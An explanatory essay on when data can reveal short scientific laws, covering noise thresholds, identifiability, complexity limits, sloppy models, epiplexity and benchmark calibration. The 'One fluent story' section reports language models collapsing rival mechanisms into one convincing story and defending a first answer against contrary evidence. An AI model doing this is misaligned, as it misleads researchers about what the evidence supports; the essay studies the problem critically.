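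The researcher can, however, calculate the threshold for several guesses at the gap. With 100 observations and the same V and k as before, the threshold is 2.2 for a gap of 5 nats, 1.3 for 20 and 0.8 for 40. If the noise is 1, the data could reveal a law with a gap of 20 nats but not one with a gap of 40. *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the threshold as a diagnostic rather than a guarantee.

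Another way is to plant a known law in artificial data and see whether the program finds it. Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, did this for the rotation of galaxies. Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter, but a rival theory called MOND changes the law of motion at very low accelerations. MOND predicts that the true acceleration is then proportional to the square root of the acceleration calculated from visible matter.

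Desmond and colleagues searched every formula with up to nine symbols, about 22 million in all, using 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. The best formulas showed little sign of the square root that MOND predicts. But when the researchers generated artificial data from MOND, they found that the search would not be expected to recover MOND's formula from that data either. The real measurements covered too narrow a range of accelerations, with too much uncertainty, to confirm or rule out such a law. Without the artificial data, the missing square root would have looked like evidence against MOND.

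### When range matters more than noise

More noise can sometimes make a law easier to recover. Guimerà and colleagues simulated two quantities with random shocks at every step and gave the program 2,000 observations. Each quantity depended on its own previous value, and the first also affected the second. With shocks of size 0.04, the first quantity stayed within such a narrow range that the program found only a good approximation to its formula. Shocks of size 0.4 pushed the system over a wider range, and the program recovered the formula exactly.

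At noise sizes 4 and 10, both above the threshold, the formula could not be recovered. The program could still determine that the first quantity affected the second, and not the other way round, by sampling many plausible formulas and counting how often each variable appeared in them. So researchers may learn what a quantity depends on before they can learn the law, though this was a simulation with only two variables.

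Near the threshold, many different formulas can describe the data about equally well. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo call such a collection a Rashomon set and say that real data usually produce one. A formula with a description length 1 nat shorter than another's is only 2.7 times as probable, while one 10 nats shorter is 22,000 times as probable. When the differences are small, it is safer to report the whole set, average its predictions, and look for a measurement for which the formulas predict different results. The logarithmic law of the wall and Barenblatt's power law form a small Rashomon set.

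### When the search finds nothing

If the shortest description of the data is a constant, there may be no law, or there may be one that is hidden by noise or depends on a variable nobody recorded. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in half of all patients and raises it by the same amount in the other half, depending on an unrecorded gene. The average effect is zero at every dose, so a plot of response against dose looks like noise around a flat line.

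Some programs hide this ambiguity by always returning a formula. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo gave PySR data that consisted of the number 31 plus noise, with 10, 100 or 1,000 points and four levels of noise. With its default settings, PySR returned a needlessly complex formula in all 12 cases. It selects the formula at which the error drops most sharply per added symbol, so it can never select a constant, because there is nothing simpler to compare it with. Their own program, which minimises description length, returned a constant every time. But it sometimes returned too simple a formula for very noisy data from a sloping line, so a constant from this program does not prove that there is no law.

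The errors of a fitted formula can suggest that a variable is missing. For example, if the drug's effect grows with the dose, the readings spread out at higher doses even though their average stays flat. Guimerà and colleagues test whether a formula's errors still depend on its inputs. In a simulated ecosystem, this test flagged two incorrect formulas and passed a nearly exact one. The test would miss an unrecorded variable that added the same amount at every dose.

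### Repeated measurements and the noise ceiling

Repeating a measurement under the same conditions shows how much of the variation is noise. Suppose readings from different patients on the same dose have a variance of 100, while repeated readings from the same patient have a variance of 40. The remaining 60 comes from lasting differences between patients. A method that knew everything lasting about each patient could therefore explain at most

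1 − 40/100 = 60%

of the variation in single readings. This is the noise ceiling. Averaging four readings per patient cuts the noise variance to 10 and raises the ceiling to 60/70, or 86%.

In the drug example, the dose alone explains nothing, while the ceiling is 60%. The gap suggests that something unrecorded about the patients matters, perhaps the gene. If repeated readings from one patient varied as much as readings from different patients, the ceiling would be zero, and better instruments or more repeats would be the first things to try. If the ceiling were high but each measured variable explained only a small part of the differences, researchers would have some reason to suspect that no short law exists, though they could never rule out an overlooked variable.

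A ceiling also depends on what stays the same between repeated measurements. A variable that changes from day to day, such as a patient's sleep, counts as noise until someone records it. An instrument that always reads too high for the same patient makes the ceiling look higher than it is. The estimate also has sampling error. With two readings from each of 20 patients, the estimated noise variance would typically be off by about 30%.

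### When a network beats a formula

If a learned predictor predicts new cases better than the best formula found so far, the formula has missed some regularity. A short formula may still exist, because the search may have failed to find it. In a test Desmond describes, five leading programs searched for a formula to fit 100,000 noise-free points from a bell curve. Only one found the curve, in a longer form than necessary, while an exhaustive search found it with seven symbols.

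If the network and the formula do equally well, the formula may still be wrong. In Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues' tests, both predicted as well as the noise allowed when it was high, because the errors of a wrong formula were small compared with the noise. At low noise, the network's errors stopped shrinking because it could not fill in the gaps between the training points exactly, while the formula chosen by description length kept improving as the noise fell. A formula that clearly beats a well-trained network on precise data is therefore a good candidate for a law.

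A formula with the wrong mechanism can predict better than the true equation. In the simulated ecosystem, air temperature affected plant growth and respiration. The program's formula for temperature used growth and respiration as inputs, and it predicted temperature better than the true equation did because the plants' response reflected random changes in temperature. Cutting down the plants would not have changed the temperature in this simulation, although the formula implies that it would.

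### Different mechanisms behind the same measurements

More data will eventually overcome noise, but more data of the same kind cannot separate equations that fit all such data equally well. For example, a quantity that grows as eᵗ satisfies both u′ = u and u″ = u, so more accurate measurements of it cannot show which equation is right. A new run that decays as e⁻ᵗ would rule out u′ = u, because only u″ = u allows it. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (2024) develops tests of whether noisy data fit only one equation.

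*Position* (McCormick, 2026) argues that this problem is normal in science that uses large observational data sets. Scientists rarely observe a cause directly. They observe proxies, indirect measurements such as symptoms or smells, and many mechanisms can produce the same pattern of proxies. A question is identifiable if its answer is the same under every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions.

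Nineteenth-century doctors who blamed disease on miasma, or bad air, had good predictors of outbreaks in foul smells, swamps, sewage and crowding. Cleaning up cities also often improved health. Germ theory fits the same observations, because dirty water and crowded housing also spread microbes. More records of smells and deaths would not have been enough to separate the two theories. Doctors needed different evidence, such as comparisons of cholera among people with different water supplies, and later the isolation of microbes in the laboratory.

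McCormick proves a general version of this. Suppose two mechanisms produce exactly the same distribution of data but imply different answers. Any method that gives a single answer is then as likely to give a particular answer under one mechanism as under the other. The probabilities of the two answers add up to at most 1, so under at least one of the mechanisms the method is wrong at least half the time, however large the data set.

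### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel's experiments show how the right measurement can settle such a question. He crossed peas that had round yellow seeds with peas that had wrinkled green ones, and all the offspring had round yellow seeds. Under his theory, each of these hybrids carries two hereditary factors for shape and two for colour, and passes on one of each pair at random. In a cross between two hybrids, a seed is wrinkled only if it receives the wrinkled factor from both parents, which happens a quarter of the time. The same holds for green.

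McCormick compares this with a deliberately crude theory that ignores the parents. In that theory, two weighted coin tosses determine each seed's traits. One coin gives "round" three-quarters of the time, and the other gives "yellow" equally often. Both theories predict the same mix of seeds from a cross between hybrids. Their predictions differ for a testcross, in which a hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled green plant that can pass on only wrinkled and green factors.

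| Seeds | Two hybrids, both theories | Testcross, Mendel | Testcross, coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round yellow | 9/16 | 1/4 | 9/16 |
| Round green | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Wrinkled yellow | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| Wrinkled green | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

McCormick also trained 60 small neural networks on simulated seeds from crosses between hybrids, then had them predict the results of the testcross. On average, the most accurate networks gave round yellow seeds a probability of almost half, when the correct value is a quarter. Other networks were trained on data from several kinds of cross, each with a label. The best of these predicted 24% to 26% for every type of seed, and their predictions differed from one another less than a third as much. But their training data included testcrosses and the first group's did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

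### One fluent story

McCormick worries in particular that a language model will reduce a large set of possible mechanisms to one convincing story, which he calls narrative collapse. People do this too, but language models do it quickly and at scale. A follow-up question can make the problem worse if the model generates support for its first answer instead of reopening the alternatives. Listing several factors doesn't solve the problem unless the list also shows which explanations exclude one another and what evidence would decide between them.

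He does not measure how often this happens, and says the rate will vary with the model and the prompt. Yu and colleagues' runs on NewtonBench offer some related evidence. A small model sometimes kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence against it, but did so less often when it had to keep track of rival hypotheses.

His main remedy is to collect data for which the surviving mechanisms make different predictions. Researchers can intervene in the system, observe it in new settings, or measure something closer to the cause. He also wants every claim about a mechanism to come with a short "mechanism card" that states the researchers' assumptions about the mechanism and the measurements, the conclusions that follow from them, and at least one result that would refute the claim. If several explanations survive, researchers should report all of them and say where they agree.

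### Objections to McCormick's argument

McCormick accepts that larger data sets will solve the problem where the new data are of a different kind. For example, more data on death rates could hardly have shown whether a cancer needs two mutations or six, but DNA from tumours gave a direct estimate. Training many models and comparing their answers has the same limitation as adding more of the same data. It measures uncertainty about predictions, but all the models may be wrong about the mechanism in the same way.

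Others may find the standard too strict, since doctors and engineers often act on partial evidence. McCormick agrees that they should, and that evidence can be valuable even if it only rules out some explanations. His standard applies to anyone who claims to have found a general mechanism. He also accepts that one mechanism can stand for several others if they all lead to the same answer to the question at hand and the accompanying story includes no further claims. He answers those who see narrative collapse as a flaw in chatbot design by saying that better design would help, but science also needs rules for reporting.

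The most important objection for simple laws is that researchers can choose the simplest explanation. McCormick replies that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption, which they should state and test. His example of seeds from crosses between hybrids supports this, because the two coins fit as well as Mendel's factors and are arguably a shorter description. A program that minimised description length would probably have chosen the coins until someone gave it data from a testcross.

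## Can complexity be judged before the search?

Researchers with limited money would like to know whether a field has a short law before they pay to search for one. No test can answer this for every field. Some measurements give partial evidence, though all of them can mislead.

### Why no general test exists

The natural measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data, but no program can compute it for every string. Suppose one could. Someone could then build it into a larger program that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. If the larger program were 10,000 bits long, it would be a 10,000-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

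Running every short program to see which ones print the data can't generally determine how complex the data is, because some programs never stop and, as Turing showed, no method can identify all of them.

In 1974 Gregory Chaitin applied a similar argument to proofs. A program could search through everything that follows from a fixed set of axioms until it found a proof that some string has a complexity above L, and then print that string. If L were much larger than the program, this would lead to the same contradiction. Every set of axioms therefore has some limit L, and nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string has a complexity above it. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, L is often no more than a few thousand bits, or a few lines of text. Nobody can therefore prove that an archive of tumour data has no one-page description, although someone who finds a short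 law can show it to others.

Most strings have no short description. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by 10 bits or more, because there are too few short programs. A long record of coin tosses is therefore almost certainly incompressible, though nobody can prove it for that particular record. This argument doesn't establish how likely data on tumours or turbulence are to have a short description, because those data don't come from coin tosses.

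The contradiction disappears if the search limits both program length and running time. About two billion programs have 30 bits or fewer, and a large computer could run each of them for a second. At 100 bits there are more than 10³⁰. Desmond and colleagues ran a search of this kind, trying every formula with up to nine symbols on their galaxy data. Such a search can rule out the formulas it covers, but not longer ones.

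### Hardness results for equations

Even a method that avoids checking candidates one by one probably can't solve every symbolic regression problem quickly. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves that a fast method for all of these problems would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for all problems of that kind.

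The proof starts from the problem of whether coins worth 6, 9 and 20, each used any number of times, can add up to exactly 43. They can't, although they can make 44. Virgolin and Pissis turn this problem into a data table with a single row, where the inputs are x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9 and x₃ = 20 and the output is 43. If addition is the only operation allowed, every formula is a sum such as x₁ + x₁ + x₃, so a formula with no error exists only if the coins can make the amount. If constants were also allowed, a formula could add whatever amount was missing, so for that case the proof includes a second row of zeros, which forces the constant to be zero.

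The tables in the proof look nothing like scientific data, because they have only one or two rows and require a perfect fit, with no penalty for long formulas. The coin puzzle is also hard only for enormous numbers, since a standard method solves it in a number of steps roughly proportional to the amount, and nobody measures anything to hundreds of digits. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) also describes this proof as limited and offers another, which represents all formulas as a network and treats the search as a known hard problem about connecting points in it.

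Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, studied equations of motion instead. In their classical version, a system has a finite number of states, and p lists the probability of each. It changes according to

dp/dt = Lp

where the matrix L contains the rates of moving between states. The experimenter receives snapshots, each of which shows exactly how every starting state has evolved after a certain time. If E is the snapshot after one unit of time, then E = e^L, and finding the equation means finding a logarithm of E.

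A matrix can have infinitely many logarithms, much as a spinning wheel photographed once a second may seem to have made a quarter turn between photos when it made one and a quarter, or two and a quarter. A system with 50 such components has about 10¹⁵ combinations even if each component allows only two possibilities, and perhaps none gives valid rates. Cubitt and colleagues proved that deciding whether any combination does is NP-hard, however precise the snapshots are.

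A researcher who knows how fast the system can change may be able to avoid this problem by taking snapshots so close together that no component completes a full turn between them. Cubitt and colleagues also give an algorithm that is practical for systems with few degrees of freedom and always finds a correct equation if one exists. They remark that the dynamics scientists meet in practice seem easier than the general case.

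These theorems show only that no method is fast for every data set, assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. Typical data from a particular field may still be easy, as typical starting rows of an automaton can be, and a nearly correct formula may be easy to find. The theorems apply equally to data on planets and data on tumours, so they don't show whether a law exists in either case and cannot help anyone choose between them.

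### Separation of scales

Shalyt and colleagues suggest checking whether the details of a system differ greatly in size, duration or energy from the pattern of interest. If they do, the pattern often has a compact description of its own. The researchers think this may be why physicists have been able to discover laws one scale at a time.

Mars has a radius of 3,400 km and orbits 228 million km from the Sun. Its slightly uneven shape changes the Sun's pull on it by less than the square of the ratio of these lengths, which is about one part in 4 billion. Kepler could therefore ignore everything about Mars except its position. In a less familiar system, researchers can compare how quickly small fluctuations fade with how quickly the averages change.

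A simple law can exist even without a clear gap between scales. Turbulent eddies come in every size, yet Kolmogorov's spectrum describes their energy with a single formula. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that scales may not separate in the behaviour of electrons in matter and in many areas of chemistry and biology, and that the search for an elegant theory there may be hopeless. They do not offer a test to distinguish an unfinished theory from irreducible complexity.

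A large gap in size can be misleading too. A single changed letter of DNA in the RAS gene can help start a tumour, though a 3 cm tumour is about a hundred million times wider than the letter. Evolution and chaos amplify small details, so researchers need to know whether the effects of those details average out, not just how small they are.

### Stiff and sloppy parameters

If researchers already have a detailed model, they can calculate how much its details matter. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, use the Fisher information matrix for this:

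g_μν = −⟨∂² log P(x)/∂θ_μ∂θ_ν⟩

P(x) is the probability that the model produces the observation x, the θs are the model's parameters, and the brackets mean an average over observations. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the observations depend on that combination. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy. If one eigenvalue is 10¹⁰ times smaller than another, the combination with the smaller eigenvalue takes about 10¹⁰ times as much data to determine, and the predictions are about 10⁵ times less sensitive to it.

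In one of their examples, particles hop at random along a row of sites. Seven parameters give the chances of staying put or hopping up to three sites to the left or right. After one step, all seven matter equally, because the particles' positions reveal each chance directly. After several steps, three combinations dominate, which are the three constants of the diffusion equation: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and how fast they spread out.

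Two rules with the same drift and the same rate of spread show how the details fade:

| Rule | At the starting site after 1 step | At the starting site after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hop one site left or right, 50% each | 0% | 7.96% |
| Stay with a chance of 75%, otherwise hop two sites left or right | 75% | 7.99% |

A handful of particles is enough to tell the rules apart after one step. After 100 steps it takes roughly 100,000.

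Machta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of a magnet with 13 parameters. They set the model at its critical point, where fluctuations come in every size, and observed fewer and fewer of its sites. Only two combinations of parameters continued to affect the observations, one for the temperature and one for the applied magnetic field. A short description can therefore emerge without a gap between scales. Models of radioactive decay and of signalling inside cells also have a few stiff combinations and many sloppy ones.

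*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compression through sloppy parameters from coarse-graining a system's states, as in the blurred automata. With sloppy parameters, many different sets of microscopic rules lead to the same large-scale behaviour.

A sloppy model is encouraging because one with fewer parameters can probably reproduce the same observations. But whether a model is sloppy depends on the choice of observations. In both of their main examples, Machta and colleagues found no hierarchy of stiff and sloppy parameter combinations at the microscopic scale, and they note that experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time should not show one either. A biologist who recorded only a tumour's volume might find two stiff combinations and conclude that the tumour was simple, although its response to a drug depended on the sloppy ones. The calculation also describes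 only the model, which may be wrong about the tumour. And a system with few parameters, or none, as in Rule 30, need not have a short cut.

### Which details matter far away

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a more general reason to expect a few variables to be enough. In essays from 2021 on what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, he argues that a small summary of a system usually contains everything about it that matters far away. For example, someone who knows how a gear is turning learns nothing more about the other end of the machine from the positions of the gear's atoms. Statisticians say that the summary screens off the details:

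P(distant events | summary, details) = P(distant events | summary)

The argument is that information about the details must pass through many intermediate steps, each of which can lose information but not restore it. Suppose a chain of people passes on a yes or no, and each person has a 1% chance of reversing it. After n people, the correlation with the original message is 0.98ⁿ, which is 13% after 100 people and 0.004% after 500. Only quantities that pass each step almost unchanged, like the total energy of an isolated gas, can still matter after a very long chain.

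Researchers can test this by checking whether extra details improve a prediction made from the summary. If they don't, a law for that prediction needs only the variables in the summary. But the argument does not show that the surviving quantities are few or easy to calculate. Living things are an exception because they copy details accurately. A lineage of *E. coli* typically goes a thousand generations or more between new mutations, so nearly all of its 4.6 million DNA letters survive many rounds of copying. Any of those letters could affect whether a later mutation is useful.

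### Counting hidden variables in a video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to count the variables of a system without a model of it. They used videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, although an angle and an angular velocity are enough to describe a single pendulum. They trained a neural network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, with a narrow layer in the middle that forced it to compress the images.

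They then counted neighbouring points to estimate how many independent variables the compressed data contained. If the data points lie along a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a surface the number quadruples, and with d variables it is multiplied by 2^d.

For a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), the answer was four, which is correct because there are two angles and two angular velocities. For a version with an elastic arm, the answer was six, also correct. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) also reports four variables for a real double pendulum, and three for a flow past a cylinder.

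Chen and colleagues used knowledge of physics that might not apply to a tumour: they rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. Columbia University's announcement gave 8 variables for the lava lamp and 24 for the fire, but nobody knows the right numbers, so the researchers could say only that the ranking looked reasonable. With 24 variables, halving the distance from a point leaves only one in 17 million of its neighbours, far too few for a reliable count from any ordinary video.

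Even a correct count of variables does not measure how long a law is. The double pendulum needs only four variables, but its motion can be chaotic and has no closed-form solution. A detailed simulation of a fast stream needs trillions of numbers to describe its state, yet its equations fit on two lines. The count also covers only the behavior in the video, so the three variables that describe a regular wake behind a cylinder would not be enough for a turbulent one.

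The choice of variables also matters, because many sets describe the same system. For instance, a pendulum's kinetic and potential energies could replace its angle and angular velocity. A second network reduced the data to the right number of variables, but Chen and colleagues had to train another network on labelled examples to translate these into familiar quantities. A law that is short in terms of angles could be very long in terms of the variables a network produces.

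### Structure that a limited observer can learn

Kolmogorov complexity assumes unlimited computing time. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi and colleagues consider only programs P that finish within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

This is description length with a limit on computing time. The program's length, |P|, is the epiplexity of the data X, which measures how much structure an observer can learn within that limit. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what the observer still cannot predict.

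A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to watch a neural network train. Suppose it first needs 5 bits to record each new symbol, and this falls steadily to 3 bits over the first million symbols, then stays there. Over those million symbols, the network used an average of 1 bit per symbol more than at the end, so it has learned roughly a million bits of structure. With random data the number of bits per symbol never falls, and with very simple data it falls almost at once, so both give estimates close to zero. A more rigorous method usually gives a figure several times smaller and takes 2 to 10 times as long, but it tends to rank data sets in a similar order.

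Finzi and colleagues measured epiplexity for the three automata that their language models had tried to predict:

| Rule | Unpredictable part | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Small | Small |
| 30 | As large as possible | Almost none |
| 54 | Medium | Large |

Each of these rules takes eight bits to state, so epiplexity does not measure the length of the underlying law. A high value means there is something to learn, and training a larger predictor may be worthwhile. A low value with a large unpredictable part could mean either noise or a short rule like rule 30.

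High epiplexity can fall when more computing is available. In another test with rule 54, one kind of network predicted the final row directly and another worked through the steps in between. With little computing, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as computing increased. Finzi and colleagues think it was learning more about the moving patterns in the rows and how they collide. Above a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step network gave the shorter description and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because that network had found the simple rule. Someone who stopped earlier would have concluded that the data needed a long explanation. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon in natural data.

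The order of the data also affects the result. A network given the final position of each chess game before the moves learned more structure than one given the moves first, although both had the same games.

### Calibration on known laws

Another approach is to test the search system instead of the field. If a system finds most of the laws that people have hidden from it but none in cancer data, its failure is evidence that cancer has no law of that kind. The strength of this evidence depends on the system's success rate.

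Let q be the probability, before the search, that the field has a law, and s the chance that the system would find it. If the system never reports a law where there is none, the probability that a law exists after a failed search is

q(1 − s)/(1 − qs)

If q is 50%, the results are:

| Chance of finding an existing law | Probability of a law after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 16.7% | 45% |
| 50% | 33% |
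| 94.4% | 5% |

The highest and lowest rates in this table are Muse-Glimmer-30B's scores on the easiest and hardest tasks in NewtonBench. Cancer is surely closer in difficulty to the hard tasks, so a failure by this model should hardly change anyone's mind about whether a simple law exists.

Researchers have also tried to recover physical laws from real data. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, planets and moons, then used symbolic regression to turn what it had learned into a formula. They recovered both Newton's law of gravitation and estimates of the bodies' masses. But they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, so the test covered only the last part of the discovery.

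Hassabis has proposed the harder test of training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it can find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In 2025 a team that included Hans-Joachim Voth of the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of language models trained only on text from before dates such as 1913. The team designed them for historical research, and with four billion parameters they are so small that a failure to find relativity would mean little.

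A success would be hard to interpret too. The answer could leak in through later prefaces, misdated texts or questions written by people who know it. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally equivalent to acceleration, and Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. A model that found general relativity from these texts would have completed a theory that was already under way. One success is also a very small sample. Researchers would need about 29 in a row to be 95% confident that a system finds at least 90% of such laws.

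A more serious problem is that test makers use laws that people have already found, or altered versions of them. A law that cancer researchers have missed for a century is probably longer than these, or involves quantities that nobody has thought to measure. A system's success rate for such laws would be lower, by an unknown amount.

Artificial worlds also tend to provide cleaner and cheaper measurements than real fields. In real fields, noise above the threshold that Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues calculated can hide a law from any method. It would be fairer to plant laws in simulated tumours with the same noise and missing measurements as real patient data, much as Desmond and colleagues planted MOND in artificial galaxy data. Some of the simulated data should contain no law, to show how often the system reports one anyway. Random tables would work, because they almost certainly have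 no short description.

### Representation, observation and computation

*The Existential Theory of Research* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes a failed search to one of three causes: the wrong representation, too few observations, or too much required computation. The theory treats an explanation as a sum of a few terms from a list of building blocks, and researchers have to recover that sum from limited measurements.

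A single click in a recording of 1,024 samples shows why representation matters. It takes one number to describe the click in a list of samples, but a description as a sum of pure tones needs all 1,024 tones. More generally, if K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of terms that a signal needs in two representations, then

K₁K₂ ≥ 1/μ²

where μ is the largest overlap between a building block of one and a building block of the other. For samples and tones μ is 1/32, so the product is at least 1,024. SINDy's failure to find Newton's law of gravitation with a library of polynomials was a failure of representation in this sense.

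A poor representation also increases the number of measurements required. Majumdar's formula says that recovering k terms from a list of N takes roughly k ln(N/k) measurements, up to a constant factor, which is about 26 for 5 terms out of 1,000. In the wrong representation, the same signal may need all 1,000 terms. The formula fails in that case, giving zero because ln 1 = 0, but his conclusion still holds because 1,000 unrelated numbers require 1,000 measurements.

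Majumdar distinguishes three situations. In the first, several short explanations fit the same data, as Mendel's factors and the weighted coins did before the testcross. In the second, the data single out one explanation, but finding it could take too long. In the third, the favourable one, the data are sufficient and a fast method works. The first two need different remedies because better measurements can separate rival explanations, but a faster algorithm cannot.

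His main theorem states that no approach can guarantee simple explanations in every representation, recovery from too few measurements, and fast exact computation in all cases. The proof combines known results that make each guarantee impossible by itself (the last only if there are no fast methods for NP-hard problems), so giving up one would not make the others achievable, although he presents the theorem as a three-way trade-off. The theory also assumes that a short explanation exists in some representation, and it has no category for a field that lacks one.
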